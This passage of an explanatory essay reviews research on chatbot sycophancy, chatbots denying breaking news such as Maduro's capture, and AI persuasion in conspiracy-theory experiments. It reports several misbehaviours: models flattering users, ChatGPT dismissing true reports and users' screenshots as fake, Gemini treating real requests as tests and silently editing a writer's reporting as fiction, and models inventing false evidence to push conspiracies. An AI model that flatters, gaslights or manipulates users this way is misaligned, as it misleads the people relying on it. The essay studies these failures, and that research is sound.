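The further shift was positive for every model. An increase of 1.16 would take a model from 50% to 76%, and an increase of 0.07 would take it to 52%. The two Llama models ignored the third party and followed the user, but about four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift came from hearing an opinion, whoever held it. The measure does not show whether a model gives the user's opinion the right weight. A user may know more about her own case than a stranger does, which would justify some extra weight. A model that gives far too much weight to everyone's opinion would score zero.

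The normative measure compares a model's probability with the one implied by its other answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 20% and rates a piece of evidence as four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule then requires an updated probability of 50%. If the model gives 60%, it has over-updated by 10 points, and if the user's agreement with the claim pushes it to 70%, its error doubles. If it had given only 40%, the same push would have brought it to the correct 50%, but because of the user's agreement rather than the evidence.

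BASIL's results fit this pattern. The user's opinion increased the models' error where they had already over-updated and usually reduced it where they had under-updated. Much of this follows from the definitions, because an estimate that is already too high gets worse when it rises. Over all cases, the typical error rose for some models and fell for others, by less than 10 percentage points either way. Before anyone stated an opinion, the models' estimates were already 20 to 45 points away from what their own answers implied, so their existing error was much larger than the change sycophancy caused.

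The researchers also tried to reduce the problem by training the smallest Llama. BayesSFT fine-tunes the model on 600 of its own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. BayesDPO gives it pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the one closer to the rule. Both reduced the total shift caused by the user's opinion, from 1.16 to 0.78 with BayesSFT and 0.70 with BayesDPO. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question instead of one, BayesDPO still helped, but BayesSFT increased the shift from 0.51 to 0.77.

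Neither method teaches a model how much weight to give a user's opinion. BASIL calculates the correct probability from the other evidence alone, and both methods train the model towards that probability whether or not the user has said anything. A model that learned this perfectly would give the user's opinion no weight, even if the user were right 90% of the time. This may be reasonable on moral questions, where it is unclear what being right 90% of the time would mean, but it would make the model stubborn on factual ones.

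### Approval or misjudged evidence

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to seek approval. Earlier work cited by Shapira and colleagues found that both people and the models that predict their preferences rate responses higher when they affirm the user. OpenAI's account of the April update describes the same thing on a large scale. Shapira and colleagues instead propose that sycophancy is a failure of a useful ability: models revise their answers in light of new information, but give the user's claim too much weight.

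Their experiments with outside sources support this, but other results are hard to explain without something like a desire to please. They told the two small models, for example, "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular wrong answer. A wish is not evidence about the answer, so a model that only misjudged evidence should have ignored it. Llama gave in to wishes 58% of the time, about as often as to statements of belief. Qwen gave in to wishes 74% of the time and to statements of belief 51%.

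A system prompt telling the models not to be overly agreeable also had different effects on different kinds of pressure.

| Kind of pressure | Llama, before and after the prompt | Qwen, before and after the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user wants the wrong answer | 58% → 4% | 74% → 42% |
| The user believes the wrong answer | 57% → 22% | 51% → 48% |
| The user says she has an argument for it | 90% → 79% | 72% → 70% |

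The prompt worked best when users expressed a wish and worst when they claimed to have an argument without saying what it was. An instruction can apparently remove much of a model's tendency to seek approval but has less effect on its habit of treating claims as evidence. Both explanations could therefore be right, at least for these models. The habit may also have come from training for approval, since rewarding agreement would teach a model that users are usually right.

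The explanations suggest different remedies. If models are seeking approval, developers should give less weight to what users like, as OpenAI decided to do. If models misjudge evidence, developers need training examples in which users and other sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the model can tell from the prompt how far to trust them. Rewarding a model only for keeping its answer could make it disbelieve users who have more recent information.

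### What agreement does to the user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that false agreement can make even a user who weighs evidence correctly more and more confident without bringing her any closer to the truth.

Suppose a user sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. She thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. She tells a chatbot that she suspects the first rule, and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If only one in ten sequences of even numbers would go up by two, this example is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. Her confidence in the first rule rises from 50% to 91%, and a second example of the same kind raises it to 99%.

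If the real rule is any three even numbers, she is now almost certain of something false, even though both examples were genuine and she applied Bayes' rule correctly to each. She wrongly assumed that the chatbot had drawn them from the real rule, when it had chosen them to fit her guess. Had she known this, she would have given them a likelihood ratio of 1 and stayed at 50%. If the chatbot had picked even numbers at random, each sequence would have had a 90% chance of breaking her guess, and one that did would have refuted it.

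The general proof supposes that a user chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable she thinks each one is, and that the chatbot then produces an example from it. On average, these examples are what she would have predicted from her own credences, so they don't change her credences on average. If 100 out of 1,000 such users favour the truth before talking to the chatbot, about 100 will favour it afterwards. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit the hypothesis she chose, so nearly all of them end up sure of it.

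Batista and Griffiths then recruited 557 people for a similar game with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the later sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
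| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who played with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident. The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to flatter anyone, but it may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit. That is a natural way to be helpful, and a test of whether the chatbot's statements were true would not detect it.

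The difference between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is large, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. The gap between sequences that fit people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could easily have been chance. The game was also short and the stakes were low, so it is weak evidence about political or religious beliefs. Still, contradicting people's guesses seems to have helped them less than ignoring the guesses. A chatbot that sets out to disagree still chooses its evidence according to what the user thinks. Users can partly protect themselves by asking for examples before they say what they believe.

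Users may not want this protection. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants rated its responses higher than those of less agreeable chatbots and were more willing to use it again. In related work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people less willing to resolve a quarrel and more convinced that they were right. A thumbs-up in the training data doesn't show whether the user learned something or became surer of a mistake.

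The effects outside the laboratory are harder to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One man came to believe, with the chatbot's encouragement, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. We can't tell from case reports how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but one would expect such encouragement to do the most harm to people already prone to delusions.

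In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and experts who tested it thought it was safer. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

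## The capture of Maduro: chatbots that denied news their users knew

A model can also go wrong by disagreeing with a user who is right. Early on 3 January 2026, American helicopters flew over Caracas, and a few hours later President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, the technology magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free default versions because most people use those.

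Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up-to-date answers. *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), an account of the test in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that Gemini cited 15 sources and that Claude could answer because it had a web search tool. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It then blamed the user's confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes WIRED's article at length. Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had come across misinformation.

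Anyone who had seen the morning's headlines knew more about the capture than these two chatbots did. According to Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a Spanish newspaper report that draws on posts in AI forums, some users showed ChatGPT screenshots as evidence, but it dismissed them as fake or as rumours, and its answers didn't change for much of the day.

### Old data or a missing search

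A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. Rzeczpospolita gives 30 September 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5.1, 15 months before the raid. WIRED called the denials expected behaviour for models with such cutoffs. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, disputes this. When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't explain why the answer changed.

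The Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, so an automated system decides which questions need it, and the companies don't disclose how it decides. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which apparently meant it used less computing power on the answer.

Other tests also gave inconsistent results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, found ChatGPT's answer corrected within a couple of hours, and guesses in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that OpenAI had patched it. But Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported on 5 January that in its own test ChatGPT treated the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Perplexity and xAI's Grok confirmed it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling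 Infinite, records the blogger still arguing with ChatGPT about Maduro in April. The testers asked different questions and may have used different versions, so their results don't show how often ChatGPT searched.

A search would probably have prevented the denials, so the Tow Center's argument is stronger. But a model that couldn't search and had no information from after September 2024 could still have answered "I don't know" instead of denying the capture.

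### What the chatbots should have believed

Suppose a model with GPT-5.1's cutoff would have given a 2% chance to the United States capturing Maduro in the next 15 months. The user then asks why it happened, assuming that it did. If people are 100 times as likely to ask this when the event has happened, the odds rise from 1:49 to 100:49, and the model should be 67% sure that Maduro has been captured. If they are only 10 times as likely to ask, because many of them repeat rumours, it should be 17% sure.

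Neither figure justifies a flat denial such as "That didn't happen." Even if the model ignored the user, it would still give the capture a 2% chance. To be 99% sure that the capture hadn't happened, it would have to treat the user's question as evidence against it, as though people were only half as likely to ask about the capture if it had happened.

The 2% is a guess and may be low. ChatGPT's own answer described recent tensions between the two countries, which should have made the capture seem less far-fetched.

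### How the chatbots could have gone wrong

A model may mistakenly treat a gap in its training data as evidence against an event that happened after the data end. For earlier events, a gap often is evidence. If a user says that the United States captured a foreign president in 2022, a model with a 2024 cutoff would almost certainly have read about it if it had happened. Suppose the chance is 99%. Then having no record divides the odds by 100, which cancels the effect of a user being 100 times likelier to ask about a real event, and the model should stay at its initial 2%. But a model whose data stop in September 2024 will have no record of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place, so the gap is not evidence either way.

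*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes a method for training a model to make this distinction, using questions about invented events and a fictional cutoff of December 2035. For an event dated before the cutoff, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of it. For a later event, the preferred answer is that the model can't know. In both cases, the model learns not to confidently invent an answer. This is useful, but it doesn't directly teach a model not to confidently deny that an event happened, which was ChatGPT's mistake.

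Another mistake is to forget how much time has passed. The 2%, spread evenly over the 460 days between the cutoff and the raid, is about 0.004% a day. A model that assumed it was still the day after its cutoff would start from 0.004%. If a user were 100 times likelier to ask when the raid had happened than when it hadn't, the question would raise that to only 0.4%, and the model could reason carefully and still deny the news because it had the wrong date.

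The chatbots also explained away the user's report as a likely hoax, though neither gave any sign of having found a hoax about a capture. The possibility of a hoax is the reason to use a ratio of 10 instead of 100. Under the assumption that someone has fooled the user, her screenshots look like part of the hoax. Jaynes's television viewer, who was sure that the announcer was a troublemaker, could ignore him for the same reason.

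### A model that wouldn't accept the year

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it refused to believe that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reported the exchange, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his own account. When he showed the model articles and images, it accused him of generating them with AI and pointed out supposed signs of fakery. He then noticed that its search tool was off, and when he turned it on, the model accepted the date. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with out-of-date instructions, so his story alone is weak evidence about the model that Google released.

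Gemini's denial that it was 2025 was much less excusable than ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, which was an unlikely event. Gemini's training data ran through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Developers finish training a model before they release it, and people then use it for months. So a model with data through 2024 should be nearly certain that 2024 is over, even before a user tells it anything.

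The problem outlasted the early version. In February 2026 the blogger jefftk asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the Department of War (*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, 2026). It correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had dismissed news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. He found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer but wasted a lot of effort getting there.

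An answer can therefore be right even when the reasoning behind it treats the facts as fiction, but such reasoning can also do harm. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* describes a newsletter writer, Alice Blair, who asked Gemini to edit her reporting on AI. The instructions gave the correct date, but Gemini treated it as a future date and edited her work as fiction without telling her. She suspects, plausibly but without proof, that Google trained the model on so many tests that it treats real requests as tests too.

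Telling a model the date may not be enough. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured open models' sense of the present in two ways. One was to ask directly what year it was. The other was to give the models openings such as "In 1960 there" and see whether a past-tense verb came next. This second test took the model's present to be the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

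The researchers then gave models instructions that stated a different year. The models named that year in 94.6% of cases when asked, but their choice of tense matched it in only 1.7%. The study doesn't show that verb tense affects how a model judges the news, and its models are much smaller than Gemini 3. But the result fits what jefftk and Blair saw, a model that could repeat the date without reasoning from it.

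A smaller error in January 2026 shows the same gap. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied that 2027 was next year in a reply that gave the date as 15 January 2026, then corrected itself. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

### When models believe documents too easily

Chatbots do not generally favor their training over what they read. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and put one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time.

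The models followed the false sentence less often when it came after they had given their own answer, with Claude's rate falling to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. They also kept more of their answers about well-known facts. In this condition, Llama 4 Maverick gave up 85% of its answers about obscure subjects but only 54% of those about famous ones. Instructions made a large difference too. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

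This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and a single false sentence is simpler than most real documents. Still, models that follow a false sentence so often don't seem inherently resistant to outside evidence. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, first sent a question without a document, and ChatGPT had already denied the news by the time they sent screenshots. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) reviews other studies in which large models rejected outside evidence that contradicted their training.

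A sensible model would take into account whether the fact could have changed. The director of a 1970s film won't change, so a sentence naming someone else is probably a mistake, but a president can lose power overnight. Jeripity Venkata checked whether frequent edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, predicted how readily models gave up their answers, and found no effect. But most of his questions were about facts that don't change, so there was little reason for the models to distinguish them from facts that do.

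### Hoaxes and fake photographs

Chatbots have good reason to doubt some of what users tell them, because people pass on hoaxes and some try to trick models on purpose. Fake pictures circulated alongside the true news of Maduro's capture. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a watermark detector to show that Google's AI tools had produced some of them, and PolitiFact found signs of AI in images of people celebrating. A chatbot that called a user's photograph fake might have been right, but it would still have been wrong to conclude that the capture was fake, since people are more likely to forge pictures of a capture when one is in the news.

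A chatbot that resists its users' claims harms those who are right. Columbia Journalism Review warns that confident denials could persuade these users that someone has manipulated them. This is worse than a chatbot simply not knowing, because the user may leave with a false belief that she didn't have before. Training a model to be less sycophantic can make such denials more likely.

Suppose 100 people ask about surprising news of this kind and, in line with the lower estimate, the event has happened in 17 of the cases. A chatbot that denies every report misinforms those 17 people, and one that accepts every report misinforms the other 83. If the threat of hoaxes justified answering without a search, the best answer would be that the report may be true but the model's information stops too early to confirm it. That answer is accurate for all 100 people, though less useful than searching.

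### When a search is worth it

A search is worthwhile if the chance of avoiding a mistake is large enough. Suppose a wrong answer about the news is 100 times as bad for the user as waiting for a search. Then the model should search whenever it would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of being wrong. A denial with a 17% chance of being wrong is far above that threshold, and one with a 2% chance is above it too. But a model that thought it was still the day after its cutoff would put the chance at 0.4% and wouldn't search, so a mistake about the date could also prevent the search that would correct it. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened in January.

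After a search, the absence of reports is finally evidence. Suppose a search finds credible reports 95% of the time if the event happened and 1% of the time if it didn't. The model's probability that Maduro had been captured would be:

| | User 10 times likelier to ask if it happened | User 100 times likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before searching | 17% | 67% |
| Search finds credible reports | 95% | 99.5% |
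| Search finds nothing | 1% | 9% |

With the more cautious estimate, a chatbot that searches misinforms about 2 of the 100 people instead of 17 or 83. A plain denial becomes reasonable only in the bottom row. Even there, the chatbot should tell a more credible user "I can't find any reports of this", since the first reports may not have reached the search engine yet.

Searching the web won't settle every disagreement between a chatbot and its user. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks in February. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%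 and answered 10%. The researchers counted this as an error, although a widely circulated figure isn't obviously worse than one from a single news report. A user who had just read the BBC article would need to know where the chatbot's number came from to judge which figure to believe.

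## Conspiracy dialogues: how far an assistant should press its own view

The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture were contradicting users who were right, but often the user has the false belief. She may think that NASA faked the moon landings, and an assistant that has read a great deal about them can tell her that it disagrees and why. If she isn't convinced, it can drop the subject or keep arguing. The better choice depends on whether more argument would change her mind, and on whether it would change her mind just as easily if the assistant were wrong.

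### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Psychologists used to think that arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories was mostly futile, because the theories satisfy needs that facts don't meet. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this view on American adults recruited online. Each participant described a theory she believed and the evidence that had persuaded her. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and she rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

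She then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. If she was in the treatment group, the researchers gave the model her reasons and her rating and instructed it to persuade her that the theory was false. If she was in the control group, the model talked to her about something else, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second, about a fifth of the initial level. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model true, one misleading and none false.

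In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper these figures come from. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. The finding looks solid, though the exact 2024 figures may not be reliable.

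Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale. But it isn't obvious that the others should have moved further. Someone who goes from 80% to 65% has reduced her odds from 4 to 1 to a little under 2 to 1, so she has treated the conversation as about twice as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. That ratio is low for several pages of detailed rebuttal, but the model was her only source for most of it.

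Under its instructions, the model would also have argued against a true theory. About 1.2% of participants named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall significantly, but there were so few of them that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

### What changed people's minds

Participants might have moved because the evidence was good, because they thought a computer must be impartial, or because somebody had finally listened to them politely. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, separated these explanations by removing one ingredient of the dialogue at a time. With 1,290 participants, the average falls were:

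| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. In that version, the model still told people that their theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy, so its bare opinion and its charm together accounted for at most about a third of the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the original effect, so knowing the AI's aim may well make people a little more resistant without the experiment showing it.

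People who trusted AI more lowered their belief in conspiracy theories more. But across three experiments, even those whose trust was well below average lowered it by 10.7 points more than a control group. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the dialogues also work when participants think they are talking to a person. So participants mostly did not change their minds out of deference to AI.

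In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, researchers had a chatbot talk with people who already believed conspiracy theories about the attacks. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that these dialogues reduced belief more than a static fact sheet did. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the fact sheet had 15 pieces of information with citations, and the chatbot said when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion. The result suggests that facts work better when they address a person's own reasons, but a conversation differs from a fact sheet in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much the tailoring mattered. One to two months later, the dialogues appeared to have made people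 less prone to other conspiracy theories in some analyses but not in others.

A wider analysis described in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* also found that arguments worked better when they addressed the specific belief. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on tailoring a message to someone's personality. One study found a clear benefit, and a much larger one found little benefit.

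### The same method works for falsehoods

People respond to what look like relevant facts, but this is less encouraging than it sounds because they can't reliably tell which of those facts are true.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly instructed a model to argue for or against it. When they used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points if the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points if it argued against. The difference in size could easily have been chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the model was about as good at spreading errors as at correcting them.

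The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards on, did nearly the same. About 23% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. In one conversation, it raised a participant's certainty that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour from 49% to 99%. Both with and without GPT-4o's safeguards, participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and its arguments as stronger, though across all the experiments the ratings slightly favoured the model that argued against.

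The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories worked about as well as before, but its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. In about 15% of the conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and when it started laying out facts it often ended up arguing against the theory.

People's belief in the theory rose even when they talked to a model whose claims were mostly accurate. This could happen if the model presented mainly the evidence for one side. Suppose 30 independent facts bear on a theory, ten in favour and 20 against, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2 for its side. Someone who knew them all would divide her odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Someone who heard only the ten in favour would multiply her odds by about 1,000, which would leave them about a million times too high even though every fact she heard was true.

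In the last experiment, the researchers told four of the most advanced models then available to argue for the theories and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Did as instructed | Change in belief (points) | Claims that were false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
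| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. So a developer can build a persuasive model that mostly refuses to mislead people in this way, but three of the four developers hadn't. Claude told fewer lies than Grok or Gemini and changed people's beliefs at least as much, which is another sign that a model doesn't need many false statements to convince someone of something false.

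Participants may have held their new beliefs loosely. After a model argued for a theory, they became only slightly more willing, if at all, to post in favour of it on social media. A second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims, also reduced their belief in the theory to below its starting level. It is reassuring that the harm was reversible, but these participants had now agreed with whichever AI they talked to last, and a user outside an experiment may never have the second conversation.

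### Why winning an argument proves little

An AI also has an advantage over human opponents that is unrelated to being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, in which AI systems competed with laypeople, professional canvassers, winners of a persuasion tournament and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose the topic, researched it in advance and could win £1,000. Coached experts could tie with the AI only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. Its advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly, which also makes its claims hard to check.

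A user who is persuaded by an assistant should treat her change of mind as evidence for its view only if the assistant is more likely to persuade people like her when the view is true than when it is false. If it would convince 30% of them either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her change of mind is not evidence that the view is correct. She has learned only that the assistant holds the view, or that somebody instructed it to argue for it.

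The experiments with GPT-4o give a rough idea of the real ratio. The average change was about the same whichever side the model took, so a typical change of mind was no evidence that the model was right. Very large changes were slightly informative. When the model without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If a coin toss had decided which side the model took, and we treat all the theories as false, about 70% of the people who moved that far would have moved in the right direction, which is better than chance but too unreliable for decisions about health.

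In the basement, the woman who doubted the AI could settle the matter by looking at the detector. She can't do that with a conversation in which the model makes a dozen checkable claims, some about metallurgy and some about who phoned whom in 2001. If she doesn't check them, she is relying on the assistant's honesty and competence just as she would if it had given her only a number. The argument feels like evidence, so she may not notice that she is deferring. (There are formal conditions under which she should defer, but her having found the argument convincing isn't one of them.)

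The debunking dialogues still had value, because nearly all the theories were false, GPT-4 Turbo's claims were nearly all true, and the researchers had good reason to choose the side it argued. But these advantages came from outside the conversation. A participant talking to Grok 4 under different instructions would have had much the same experience and come away with a worse belief.

### What OpenAI tells its models

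A user's main outside protection is whatever the developer has trained the assistant to do. OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec, and the first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to the list in thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. If a user said that the Earth was flat, an assistant following that default could presumably tell her that it is round, but it shouldn't keep trying to persuade her when she disagreed. Another default told the model to assume an objective point of view, and the two conflict whenever the user rejects the objective view.

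OpenAI later published a much longer version of its Model Spec, with a section called "Seek the truth together". Its announcement says that models should help users make their own best decisions, be objective by default, and not steer users with an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a second blog post, lists rules against lying and sycophancy and a rule to express uncertainty. Together, these principles make it clearer that the assistant should tell the flat-Earther she is wrong. They don't settle how long it should argue with her, since an assistant could argue for an hour with no agenda except correcting her about the shape of the Earth.

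The longer version treats moral and political questions differently. It calls for perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and puts almost no topic off limits, so a user who asks whether eating meat is wrong should be able to get the best case on either side. That seems right where people disagree about values, but it would be a mistake to treat the flat-Earth view as one end of such a spectrum. The difficult cases are in between. Whether a minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but people's answers tend to follow their politics, and an assistant that treats it as a matter of taste will withhold useful evidence.

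The rules also have limits that a user might not notice. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, and the rule against lying is a user-level one, so OpenAI doesn't fix it for everybody. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity, but only in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. When a company builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, the company writes the instructions, as the researchers did when they told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories.

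A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour either. When the longer version of OpenAI's rules came out, The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether the next models would follow it, and within months OpenAI had to withdraw the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is better evidence of the rules' effect than their text is, and it shows progress since GPT-4o. Anthropic's and Google's models failed the same test, whatever their developers intended.

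### How long to argue

If the assistant has good evidence and honest instructions but the user still disagrees, it could state its view once, argue for as long as she is willing, or keep its view to itself unless she asks.

The best reason for an assistant to state its view only once is that a single message has most of the effect of a full dialogue. In a second experiment in *Just the Facts*, which used GPT-5.2, a full dialogue reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and an unrelated chat by 1.4. After subtracting the effect of the unrelated chat, the message kept about 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. A user who has read one good message has most of the evidence she would get from a long argument, and she can think about it in her own time. Stating the view once also protects her epistemic autonomy, her ability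 to form beliefs by weighing the reasons herself, because repetition adds pressure without adding reasons.

But the user may have an objection that the single message didn't answer. If the assistant stops arguing as soon as she raises it, it gives up when argument would be most useful to both of them, because her objection may be something the assistant didn't know. So it has good reason to continue while she is willing. Asking her first seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, since people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds changed their views almost as much as those who didn't.

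But an assistant should argue at length only if the user can change its mind. In all these experiments the model couldn't change its mind, because the researchers had told it which side to take. An assistant that held its position whatever the user said would be using its advantage in speed and knowledge on someone who had no way to correct it.

The case for keeping quiet is that an assistant is right less often when it disagrees with its user than it is in general. Suppose it answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the user answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they disagree on 140. The assistant is right on 95 of those and the user on 45, so the assistant is right only 68% of the time. If it persuades her a fifth of the time, whoever is right, it corrects 19 of her mistakes and talks her out of nine correct answers. On a subject where she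 is right 98% of the time, perhaps her own job, it corrects about four mistakes and talks her out of about ten correct answers. And if millions of people use the same assistant, they will all hear the same mistakes.

This is a serious argument against the assistant pressing its view, but a weaker one against stating it. If the assistant says nothing, she keeps all her mistakes, and some, such as believing she can safely stop taking her medication, could kill her. The argument also assumes that she can't tell a good argument from a bad one. The assistant can improve her chances by saying how sure it is, giving the strongest fact on her side as well as its own, and pointing to something she can check without its help. She can then do better than she would with persuasion alone, which would succeed a fifth of the time in either direction.

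On factual questions, the assistant should usually state its disagreement once, with the evidence, and continue only if the user wants to. How hard it presses should depend on how likely it is to be right about that question, given that she disagrees. It is almost certainly right that the Earth isn't flat, so the only reason to stop is that she has had enough. It is much less likely to be right about what happened in Caracas that morning, so it should ask her questions.

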